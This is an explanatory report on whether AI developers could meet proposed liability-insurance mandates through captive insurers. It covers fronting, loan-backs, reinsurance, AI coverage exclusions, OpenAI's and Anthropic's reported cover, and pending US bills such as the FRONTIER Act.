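# Captive insurance and AI developers: being covered without transferring risk

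## How a captive insurer works and when risk leaves the company

A captive is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. That business, called the parent, provides the captive's starting capital and then pays it premiums for policies, much as it would pay an outside insurer. Companies have used captives for decades to cover property, lawsuits and employee injuries. About 90% of Fortune 500 companies have one, according to *Captive Insurance Companies*, an overview from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are US state insurance regulators.

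Captives matter for artificial intelligence because of proposals for an insurance mandate, which would legally require AI developers to carry insurance, or prove that they can pay, for harm their systems do to other people. A developer might comply by buying a policy from its own captive. The policy would be valid but still backed by the developer's own money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects the largest AI firms to do this if a mandate lets them. Trout has a commercial interest in the question because he works for an AI insurance firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. But regulators describe captives in much the same way. The NAIC calls them "essentially a form of self-insurance", which means bearing one's own losses, with or without money set aside for them.

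Some captives are more than that, because they buy cover from outsiders. Telling the two situations apart takes a little insurance vocabulary.

### Liability insurance and reinsurance

Under a liability policy, an insurer pays damages that the policyholder owes to someone else, up to the policy limit. The policyholder pays a premium, usually once a year. Many policies also have a retention, which is the part of a loss the policyholder must pay before the insurer pays anything.

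Suppose a software company buys a policy with a $10 million limit above a $1 million retention. If a customer wins $4 million in court, the company pays $1 million and the insurer pays $3 million. If the customer wins $15 million, the company pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the company pays the remaining $4 million.

A premium can be a small fraction of the limit because few policyholders have a large claim in any one year, and the insurer pays those claims out of everybody's premiums. Trout gives typical prices of 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit for cyber insurance, and 0.3% to 3% for policies that cover mistakes in technology products and services. At 0.3% to 3%, the software company would pay between $30,000 and $300,000 a year. New and potentially catastrophic risks cost far more to insure. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a frontier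 AI developer buying a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would pay about 6% to 10% of the limit.

Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance. The software company's insurer might keep the first $2 million of its exposure and pay reinsurers to bear the next $8 million. Reinsurers rarely start paying below $250,000 per incident, according to *How Do Captive Insurers Use Reinsurance?*. The policyholder normally has no contract with the reinsurer. If the reinsurer fails to pay, the insurer still owes the policyholder the whole amount.

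### Setting up a captive

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) writes the global standards for insurance regulation. Its *Application Paper on the Regulation and Supervision of Captive Insurers* (2015) describes the usual steps for setting up a captive. The parent first chooses a domicile, the state or country that will license the captive and supervise its solvency. The domicile need not be near the parent's business, and NAIC counts more than 70 jurisdictions with some form of captive law. The parent then submits a business plan with a projected balance sheet, the kinds of cover the captive will sell, the limits on its policies and the reinsurers it plans to use.

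Before licensing a captive, the domicile's regulator wants proof that the captive has its capital. IAIS notes that some captives meet part of the requirement without cash, using a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) or shares that the parent has only partly paid for. The parent still owes the rest of the share price, and IAIS warns supervisors that an event bad enough to hurt the captive may also leave the parent unable to pay it.

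Once it has a licence, the captive issues a policy, collects the premium and invests its money until a claim arrives. Captives rarely have their own staff or premises. A specialist firm, the insurance manager, usually does the daily work under a board that often includes the parent's risk managers.

Regulators tend to supervise captives more lightly than ordinary insurers because a captive that insures only its parent's warehouses, for example, harms only the parent if it fails. When the law requires liability cover, injured third parties may also depend on the captive's money. The IAIS ranks compulsory liability insurance, where victims can claim directly from the insurer, among the riskiest business a captive can write, and suggests that supervisors consider rules close to those for commercial insurers. A captive policy written to satisfy an AI mandate could well fall into this category.

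A pure captive insures only its parent and the parent's other companies. Utah Insurance Department's *Captives & Risk Retention Groups* defines a group captive as one that belongs to two or more unrelated organisations and insures all of them. If the members agree to share losses, part of one member's loss falls on the others.

A company that does not want to form a captive can rent part of someone else's. Often it rents a protected cell, a compartment of an insurance company whose assets and debts are legally separate from those of the other compartments. If a cell runs out of money, its creditors cannot claim the other cells' assets, though in some circumstances they can claim the insurance company's shared funds. IAIS cautions that not every country has a law on cells, so a court abroad might not recognize the separation.

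Two more arrangements recur whenever captives face an insurance requirement. The first is fronting, in which a licensed insurer issues the policy, then passes most or all of the risk to another insurer, often the customer's captive, through a reinsurance contract. Fronting is used because some laws accept a compulsory policy only from an insurer licensed by the state where the policyholder will use it, and a captive licensed in Vermont or Bermuda may not qualify elsewhere. *How Do Captive Insurers Use Reinsurance?* describes the licensed insurer as issuing the policy "without the intention of assuming all (or any) of the risk". That insurer is still the company named on the policy and is responsible to victims.

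The other is the loan-back, in which a captive lends its premiums or capital to its parent. The parent can use the cash in its business, and the captive's accounts show the loan as an asset in place of the cash. The loan is worth only what the parent can repay. IAIS advises supervisors to decide whether such a loan should count towards the captive's solvency at all, and to examine the parent's finances and how the captive would fare under stress before allowing it.

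A captive may or may not achieve risk transfer, which means that an unrelated party pays the loss from its own capital. A payment from parent to captive transfers no risk in this sense, because the parent owns the captive. US tax courts have their own test for whether a captive's policy counts as insurance.

### Why firms use captives, and how many there are

Saving money is a common reason to form a captive, and most captives have nothing to do with avoiding an insurance requirement. A company that buys from its own captive avoids paying for an outside insurer's overheads and profit margin, and in years with few claims it keeps the premiums and the income from investing them. AM Best, a credit rating firm for insurers, calculates that the roughly 150 US captives it rates produced more than $8 billion in savings over five years (Naik, 2026, *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive'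 Growth*).

Other companies form captives because insurers will not sell them the cover they need. Law firms in 20 jurisdictions, whose views are summarised in Hickson's *GILC Captives Report* (2026), attribute the recent growth in captives to rising premiums, insurers' reluctance to take on more risk, and increasingly complex risks. Oil and gas companies began using captives about fifty years ago to cover spills and other disasters that were hard to insure, and brokers now expect data-centre owners to do the same. Zurich's *Captives can help manage real risk of artificial intelligence* (2024) recommends captives where outside insurers offer too little AI cover. Zurich also has a financial interest in recommending them, since large insurers earn money from servicing captives.

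Because a captive is an insurance company, it also gives its parent access to reinsurers, which mostly deal with insurers. IAIS observes that some companies form captives solely for this access.

Trout adds another motive for using a captive, which is that the company has less information to share. An outside insurer asks questions before it quotes a price. Avoiding those questions saves an ordinary manufacturer a little effort, but getting an AI developer to answer them might be much of the purpose of a mandate.

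Nobody knows exactly how many captives exist. Naik cites a count of more than 6,000 from the trade publication Captive Review. Together these captives write about $240 billion of premium a year, up nearly a fifth from two years earlier. NAIC gives about 8,000. *Global Captive Market Grows as US, Offshore Domiciles Compete* (2025) reports 6,290 at the end of 2024, excluding very small captives and individual cells. Captive International's *Captives by the numbers 2026* (2026) attributes the differences to definitions and to domiciles that do not report. Vermont, the largest domicile, had 707 captives at the end of 2025, according to *Vermont Department of Financial Regulation, Captive Insurance Division*.

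Estimates of premium are further apart. *Corporate captive insurance boom defies expectations* (Araullo, 2026) gives a total of around $80 billion, which is hard to believe because the captives that Marsh, the world's biggest insurance broker, manages for its clients wrote $79.1 billion by themselves in 2025 (*Marsh 2026 Benchmarking Report Highlights Continued Captive Growth*, 2026). The $240 billion estimate is more plausible.

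The typical captive is small compared with the sums in AI proposals. Marsh's single-parent captives, which make up about three-quarters of the vehicles it manages, write $9.1 million of premium on average, across four kinds of cover. The growth is also not universal. Insurance Insider's *Connect the Dots* cites data from Ferma, the European federation of risk managers, and the accounting firm PwC, in which the share of insurance buyers who reported using a captive fell from 37% to 27% as commercial insurance got cheaper. Captives also close often. Vermont has issued 1,413 licences since 1981, and Captive International reports that about half of those captives have since shut. An orderly closure harms no one, but injuries can take years to come to light, and late claimants still need someone to pay them.

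### The two purposes of an insurance mandate

One purpose of an insurance mandate is to provide money for victims. If a court orders a company to pay $1 billion but the company has only $300 million, victims can collect at most $300 million from it. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and the prospect of those damages deters such a company less. Insurance makes someone else's capital available to pay them.

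The other purpose is to bring in an outside party that has capital at stake and therefore prices and checks the risk. Suppose the company with $300 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $3 million. Suppose also that a precaution costing $4 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $5 million a year, which is more than it costs, but it would save the company only $1.5 million, so a company that looks only at its own money will not buy it.

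If the company instead has to insure the full $1 billion with an outside insurer, the insurer must charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If the insurer can see that the company has taken the precaution, it can afford to charge $5 million less, so the company now gains by spending the $4 million. Trout describes the effect as drawing expected losses forward and spreading them over time. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear power plants, works roughly this way. It employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and adjusts premiums according to what they find.

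If a pure captive replaces the outside insurer, the incentive disappears. The captive can cut its premium by $5 million, but the group as a whole saves nothing, because the parent pays that premium to its own subsidiary. The precaution is still worth $1.5 million to the group.

Scholars disagree about how well outside insurers do this job. They need to see how careful a customer is, and Trout concedes that pricing the risks of a particular AI company's technology will be difficult. Insurers can still make cover conditional on certain safeguards, or set premiums by crude measures such as the scale of a company's operations. Insurance also gives customers less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Sceptics such as the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers,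 or that helped customers dodge liability with box-ticking exercises. Trout argues that whether insurance reduces harm overall depends on the market, and that insurers have done best with rare, very large losses. In studies of pollution, insurance against catastrophic events such as oil spills seems to have reduced harm, while insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increased it.

A captive holding $1 billion in cash, beyond its parent's reach, would pay victims in full without any outsider having looked at the parent's safety practices. The parent might still take more care than before, because $1 billion of its own money would be at stake. For that reason, some economists treat a requirement to hold assets as an alternative to compulsory insurance. Trout objects that a pure captive would do little about the other reasons AI companies take too little care, such as overconfidence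 and the race for market share.

### One claim, four arrangements

Suppose the law requires an AI developer to carry $1 billion of liability insurance, and a court then orders it to pay victims $1 billion. The policy covers the full award with no retention, and any outside insurers and reinsurers remain solvent. The developer could have met the insurance requirement in any of four ways.

| Arrangement | Who pays if the parent is solvent | Who pays if the parent is bankrupt |
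|---|---|---|
| A. Outside insurer | The insurer pays $1 billion | The insurer pays $1 billion |
| B. Pure captive that has lent money to its parent | The captive pays $150 million, including the repaid loan; the parent pays $850 million | The captive pays $30 million; victims claim the rest in the bankruptcy |
| C. Licensed insurer that passes everything to the captive in B | The licensed insurer pays $1 billion, then collects from the captive and, if it has a guarantee, from the parent | The licensed insurer pays $1 billion and may lose $970 million of it |
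| D. Captive that buys reinsurance | The captive pays $100 million; reinsurers pay $900 million | The same, if the captive still has its cash and the reinsurance contract is sound |

**A. An outside insurer.** The developer pays a premium of $50 million, or 5% of the limit. When the claim comes, the insurer pays $1 billion from its own funds, and the developer's cost stays at $50 million. The insurer normally has to pay even if the developer goes bankrupt, so the victims do not need the developer to stay in business. This is the plainest form of risk transfer, but the developer may not be able to buy it. The premium is below Trout's range of 6% to 10%, and Trout expects that insurers would mostly refuse to offer limits much above $500 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, however, argues that AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

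**B: a pure captive.** On paper, the developer has a $1 billion policy from its captive. It has put $100 million of capital into the captive and paid a $50 million premium. The captive has lent $120 million of that $150 million back to the developer and keeps the other $30 million in cash.

If the parent is solvent, it repays the loan and the captive pays out all $150 million. The parent lost in court, so it still owes the remaining $850 million and has to find it elsewhere. All $1 billion originally came from the parent. The victims still get paid, however, and for a developer with tens of billions in liquid assets, this may be good enough as far as compensation goes.

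If the parent is bankrupt, the captive has $30 million, or three cents for each dollar of the claim, plus a $120 million loan that the parent can no longer repay in full. If the parent's creditors receive ten cents on the dollar, the loan yields $12 million and the victims recover a little under $100 million more from the parent's estate. Including the captive's $30 million, they receive around $140 million. Without the loan-back, the captive would have had its full $150 million, which is better but still only 15% of the claim. Bankruptcy is a real possibility here, because a $1 billion judgment could itself cause it.

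A careful regulator in the captive's domicile could prevent much of this. IAIS says supervisors should have the power to make a captive hold enough to meet its largest possible claims in a given period. For a $1 billion policy, that would mean about $1 billion, or reinsurance to match. But IAIS also allows lower capital requirements for captives than for other insurers, so much depends on how the regulator uses its discretion.

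**C: a licensed insurer in front of the captive.** A licensed insurer issues the $1 billion policy and reinsures all of it with the captive from B. Victims are much better off because the licensed insurer owes them $1 billion whatever happens to the developer or the captive.

The insurer then seeks reimbursement from the captive, which has at most $150 million. The developer that owns the captive does not automatically owe the other $850 million, even if it is solvent, because the captive is a separate company and owners are not normally liable for a company's debts. A licensed insurer that understands this will ask for a guarantee from the developer, or for collateral, meaning assets or bank guarantees that secure the captive's promise to pay. If the developer has given a guarantee and is solvent, it bears the whole loss. If it is bankrupt and there is no collateral, the insurer recovers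 the $30 million in cash plus whatever the loan yields, and loses the rest.

Fronting can move risk out of the company, but mainly the risk that the developer will fail to pay. The more collateral the insurer holds, the less of that risk it carries. If it holds $1 billion of good collateral, the victims' compensation is secure and the insurer has almost nothing to lose, so it has little reason to ask how the developer tests its models. An insurer with no collateral has strong reason to study the developer's finances, and some reason to study its safety practices, because an accident could bankrupt the developer.

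**D: a captive with reinsurance.** The captive issues the $1 billion policy, pays the first $100 million of any loss itself and buys $900 million of reinsurance from unrelated firms. It makes no loan to its parent. It starts with the same $150 million, so even if the reinsurance cost the entire $50 million premium, it would have $100 million left to cover its own share.

If the parent is solvent, the captive pays $100 million and the reinsurers pay $900 million. The result should be the same if the parent is bankrupt. The parent's creditors can take over its shares in the captive, but the captive has to pay its own claims before its shareholders receive anything.

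This arrangement can fail if the captive has lost or lent its $100 million and is insolvent too. The reinsurers' contract is with the captive, not the victims, so whether they pay, and whom, depends on its wording. If they promised only to reimburse claims the captive has already paid, they may never have to pay, because the captive has no cash to pay claims first. If they promised to pay whatever the captive owes, they must pay the $900 million, but it may go to the captive's liquidator unless the contract gives victims a direct right to it.

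Apart from that, D does transfer risk, because outside capital bears 90% of the loss. The reinsurers could lose $900 million, so they have the same reasons as the insurer in A to price the risk and inspect the company. The $100 million that stays in the captive works like a large retention, a common way for insurers to give a customer a reason to be careful.

It is hard to tell how many captives look like this. According to *Marsh 2026 Benchmarking Report Highlights Continued Captive Growth*, more than a third of the single-parent captives that Marsh manages took part in some form of reinsurance in 2025, and all its captives together passed $11.5 billion, about 15% of their premium, to reinsurers. Reinsurers would probably bear more than 15% of catastrophic losses, because cover for rare, very large losses costs less per dollar than cover for small ones. Even so, the captives keep most of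 the money their parents pay them. An AI developer that wanted arrangement D would also face the shortage that affects A, because its captive could pass on $900 million of AI risk only if reinsurers were willing to sell that much cover.

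## What cover AI developers have, and their interest in captives

AI developers seldom disclose how much insurance they carry. The main evidence is a Financial Times report from October 2025 on OpenAI and Anthropic, and the prospectus Anthropic filed a year later to sell shares to the public. Both sources suggest that the companies hold much less outside cover than they could need, and OpenAI has at least discussed using a captive to fill the gap.

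### OpenAI's cover and its talk of a captive

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI, with Aon as its insurance broker, had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to a Reuters summary by Dey, one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was significantly lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats the $300 million figure with the qualifier "reportedly", so it does not independently confirm it.

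The $300 million figure for OpenAI's cover is at least plausible, given Trout's view that insurers would mostly refuse to offer limits much above $500 million. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the Financial Times that insurers broadly lack "enough capacity" (the total amount they are willing to put at risk) for companies that build models. CSIS finds that the new specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, so OpenAI would need six to twelve of them to reach $300 million.

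Price was probably not the main obstacle. If the annual premium is 6% to 10% of the limit, as Trout estimates, $300 million of catastrophe cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. OpenAI had roughly $60 billion of investors' money at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside some of that money as self-insurance and had discussed establishing a captive. Money that a company earmarks for lawsuits stays in its own accounts, where managers can spend it on something else and any creditor can claim it. A captive would keep the money in a separate, supervised company, but neither option brings in outside capital by itself.

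OpenAI was also facing large lawsuits, including copyright claims from the New York Times and a group of authors. Insurers rarely sell cover for a lawsuit already filed. Even in a healthy insurance market, a captive could only have been a way to save up for those cases. The shortage of cover matters more for harms that have not happened yet.

None of the later sources cited here reports that OpenAI or Anthropic has formed a captive. This is weak evidence that neither has one, because companies have little reason to announce it. Naik asked Michael Serricchio, who leads Marsh's captive business in the United States and Canada, about captives for AI data centres. Serricchio declined to discuss individual companies because such deals are sensitive.

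### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its planned share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026. The filing warns that Anthropic's current insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for liabilities from AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warns that a catastrophe could be too large for any single insurer and potentially for the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and that insurers may lack the expertise to cover such harm (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

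These warnings should carry somewhat less weight because companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly so that shareholders cannot later complain that they were not told. The quoted passages also give no policy limits, so they do not show whether Anthropic has more or less cover than OpenAI. But the passages do show that Anthropic is not relying on insurance to pay for the worst cases.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers a company's leaders when someone sues them over how they run it. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's legal losses. If a developer indemnifies a customer against copyright claims over the model's output, and a court orders that customer to pay $80 million, the developer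 owes the customer $80 million. If the developer has made the same promise to a thousand customers, one flaw in the model could produce a thousand such bills. Insurance would pay only up to the policy's limit, and the developer would bear the rest.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors who accused it of infringing their copyrights. It is the largest copyright settlement in history, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026).

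Accounts differ on who paid for Anthropic's settlement. CSIS describes the money as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet, which suggests that Anthropic paid all of it. The Financial Times had reported only that Anthropic was partly using its own funds, and EconoFact considers the company's share unclear. Sellers, writing after the prospectus came out, says Anthropic's insurance "didn't fully pay for" the settlement. Most likely, insurers paid some of it and Anthropic paid the rest, but none of these sources gives the split.

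Anthropic could afford the settlement. The company has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the settlement is little more than 1% of that. Today Anthropic is far from judgment-proof against a claim of $1 billion or $2 billion, so victims would not need an insurer to collect.

That could change, because the money has other uses. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its $131 billion in cash. Future revenue may pay for much of that, but a developer that has plenty of cash when it releases a model could be short of money by the time injuries come to light. A well-funded captive that could not lend to its parent would give victims some protection against this. It would not help much with a catastrophe on the scale the prospectus describes, because the damages might exceed the entire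 $131 billion.

### Why insurers hold back

Insurers normally price a risk from records of past losses, but they have few for AI. EconoFact adds that the records they do have may be a poor guide because the technology is changing so quickly. The Financial Times reported that insurers also fear "nuclear verdicts", or exceptionally large damages awards, against young technology companies. In 2025, for example, a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driving software.

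CSIS draws on a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, which used a standard list of nine conditions that make a risk insurable. Generative AI fails three of them outright. Insurers cannot set an upper limit on possible losses, they cannot estimate how often losses will occur, and they know much less than their customers about how those customers use and control AI. CSIS considers the last problem the most fundamental, and argues that the others would be easier to fix once insurers could see what they were covering.

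Even an insurer with good information would have to worry about many claims arriving at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. The insurer should expect ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the businesses have accidents independently, it would receive more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so an insurer with $200 million available could nearly always pay.

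If all 1,000 businesses rely on the same AI model, and the 1% risk is that the model fails for everyone, the average cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other year, so it would need 50 times as much money available to make the same promise.

Real cases would fall between these extremes, since businesses use different models and a flaw would not hurt all of them equally. But many companies rely on the same few models. CSIS warns that one model's failure could trigger thousands of losses among unrelated policyholders, and compares the danger to terrorism or a pandemic. Reinsurance does not solve the problem if the same event hits all the insurers a reinsurer covers.

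The developer is in the worst position because many of those thousands of claims could lead back to it. An insurer that covers both the developer and some of its customers might have to pay on all their policies after a single failure. The insurer can limit this risk by offering the developer a low limit or refusing to cover it.

The shortage of AI cover may not be permanent. Cyber insurance went through a similar period, and CSIS estimates that its market took about 20 years to mature. A few insurers already sell AI cover. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern AI before agreeing to cover them. Supporters of an insurance mandate hope for this kind of outside checking, but cover of $25 million to $50 million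 per customer is too small for the largest developers.

### How exclusions push risk back

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. If a company's chatbot injured someone, the general liability policy might pay because nothing in it excluded the claim. Insurers are now writing exclusions, clauses that remove a type of loss from coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced one for general liability policies. It removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI, as Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* explains. Some insurers have gone further in policies for directors and employers, with "absolute" exclusions for any claim that arises from using or developing AI.

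CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. An approval lets an insurer add the exclusion when a customer renews, and CSIS believes that most existing policies still cover AI. Fenwick, a law firm that advises policyholders, finds that cyber insurance remains the most dependable source of AI cover, though it was not designed for harm caused by a model's output. Exclusions may be hard to enforce when nobody can prove that AI was involved, for example in writing the malware behind a cyberattack.

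An exclusion in a developer's own policy leaves the developer to bear a loss that its insurer would once have paid. An exclusion in a customer's policy affects the developer less directly. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a developer's model to answer questions, and a patient who follows one of the answers takes a dangerous dose. The patient sues the pharmacy. Under an older policy, the pharmacy's insurer pays the patient and may then try to recover the money from the developer. With an exclusion, the pharmacy has to pay the patient itself, which gives it a strong reason to pursue the developer. If the pharmacy cannot pay, the patient has more reason to sue the developer too.

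The contract between the pharmacy and the developer then largely determines who bears the loss. If the developer has capped its liability to the pharmacy at, say, a year's fees, most of the loss stays with the pharmacy. CSIS expects this to be the usual result, with developers' caps pushing risk down to businesses and then to consumers. If the developer has promised an uncapped indemnity that covers the claim, the loss goes back to the developer. Anthropic's prospectus shows that developers do give some uncapped indemnities, and customers who lose their own insurance are likely to ask for more of them.

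Fenwick suggests that companies consider captives for the gaps that exclusions leave. The captive can issue a "difference in conditions" policy, which pays when an exclusion or a low limit on AI claims prevents the company's ordinary policies from paying. It can also pay the company's retention under an outside policy, and that retention may be larger for AI risks. Unless the captive buys reinsurance, the company still bears the risk.

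### Captives that technology companies already have

A large technology company may not need to form a new captive. Microsoft already has one, and Washington State's insurance regulator has issued an order about it. Since about 90% of Fortune 500 companies have captives, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta probably do too.

Building AI data centres is giving such companies more reasons to use captives. Serricchio told Naik to expect "explosive growth" in captives that insure data-centre risks, including construction, property damage and liability. Marsh earns money from managing captives, so it has an interest in that forecast, but the reasons behind it are credible. AI data centres are often larger than anything insurers have covered before, and developers build many of them on cheap land exposed to tornadoes, floods or drought.

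Insuring a company's own buildings through a captive puts few outsiders at risk, so the growth of data-centre captives matters here mainly because it makes it easier to insure harm caused by AI models the same way. A company that already has a licensed captive, a manager and a board could add such a policy with much less work than starting from nothing, although it would still need capital to back the policy.

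### A shortage of cover or a wish to avoid scrutiny?

A developer might use a captive because it can't buy enough insurance elsewhere, or because it wants to avoid an outside insurer's questions. The evidence so far mostly supports the first explanation. OpenAI reportedly worked with a broker and bought outside cover, and discussed a captive because that cover was too small. Aon's account of the market, the low limits on specialist policies and the spread of exclusions are also consistent with this explanation. Trout's suggestion that captives let developers share less information is a reasonable prediction, but none of the sources here reports a developer turning down cover to keep its safety practices private.

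The evidence is thin, however. OpenAI's plans are known only from unnamed people in one newspaper article, and a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to say so. The two explanations also overlap. If insurers offer low limits partly because they cannot see how a developer manages its risks, a developer that keeps those details to itself contributes to the shortage. More openness might get it more cover, but insurers would still face the danger of thousands of claims at once.

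Cost is another motive for using a captive, and it can have the same effect as secrecy. At a captive insurance conference in Bermuda in June 2026, the KPMG consultant Troy Dort warned of "orphaned AI risk" that sits on companies' balance sheets because no policy covers it. In an informal poll, nobody in the audience had AI liability cover, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurance industry yet to catch up with AI risk*, though the audience was not made up of AI developers, so the poll is weak evidence about them. Dort recommended adding AI cover to existing policies or to a captive, rather than paying ordinary insurers extra while they work out how to cover the risk. This is sensible for a company that wants to save money, but one purpose of an insurance mandate would be to have an outside insurer work out the risk.

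How a developer arranges its insurance would indicate its motive better than anything it says. If outside insurers will sell $300 million of cover, and the developer buys all of it and uses a captive only for losses above that, the natural explanation is a shortage of cover. If it instead uses the captive for the first $300 million and buys no reinsurance, it has passed up cover it could have bought. It may only be saving on premiums, but a regulator would have good reason to ask why.

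## Proposals to make AI developers insure, and whether a captive would satisfy them

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union appears to require developers of general-purpose AI models to carry liability insurance, although some US states require it for driverless cars. Legal scholars have proposed a mandate, but the leading bills rely on audits, disclosure and lawsuits instead. Lawmakers have therefore not had to decide which insurers would be acceptable, or whether a developer could use its own captive.

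### Audits and verifiers instead of insurers

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its demands grow with the size of the company. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

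- Every covered developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO). This is a private body, licensed by the Commerce Department, that judges whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

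If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order. But a fine does not compensate victims, and Trahan's summary lists no duty to insure.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) describes two state measures that also rely on IVOs. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited. Connecticut's 2026 AI law creates a pilot under which the state may approve up to five IVOs, and a company they certify gets some help in court but not full protection. Weil mentions no insurance requirement in either. If anything, this kind of legal protection reduces a company's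 need for insurance, because it leaves less liability to insure.

An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would go further than Connecticut's law. It would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" that the developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Illinois separately enacted an AI law in July modelled on those of California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*).

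California's SB 53 requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the fine cannot exceed $1 million, even if an incident causes over 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance. The Commission omitted that requirement from the AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022 and left the question of insurance to a later review. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive.

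### More liability, but no duty to insure

The Trump administration has moved towards using lawsuits to keep AI developers careful. In July 2026 it was still considering an independent watchdog for AI models, similar to the body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

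President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of control. On October 9 his AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm. But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt whether existing law is strong enough. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide the blame between the developer and the business using its model.

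Several proposals would strengthen that law. Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators want to place a legal duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

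The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or its model defective. The bill would apply to events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or cause $1 billion in property damage. The summary does not list a requirement for developers to carry insurance.

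Strict liability would make it easier for victims to win in court, but it would not help them collect from a judgment-proof developer.

Stricter liability could also lead to more captives, because developers would want more cover and outside insurers are already reluctant to sell it. Without a mandate, a developer could fill the gap with a captive or leave it unfilled.

### Weil's argument for insurers as judges of safety

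Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the best-developed argument that insurers should take over the job of the IVOs. He starts from a conflict of interest in the IVO proposals, under which developers would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. A strict IVO would lose customers to a lenient one, because developers could shop around, much as companies issuing securities before the 2008 financial crisis could shop around for the best credit rating.

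The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to guard against this. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. Weil objects to such safeguards because a government would need the expertise it was trying to hire in order to spot a lenient verifier.

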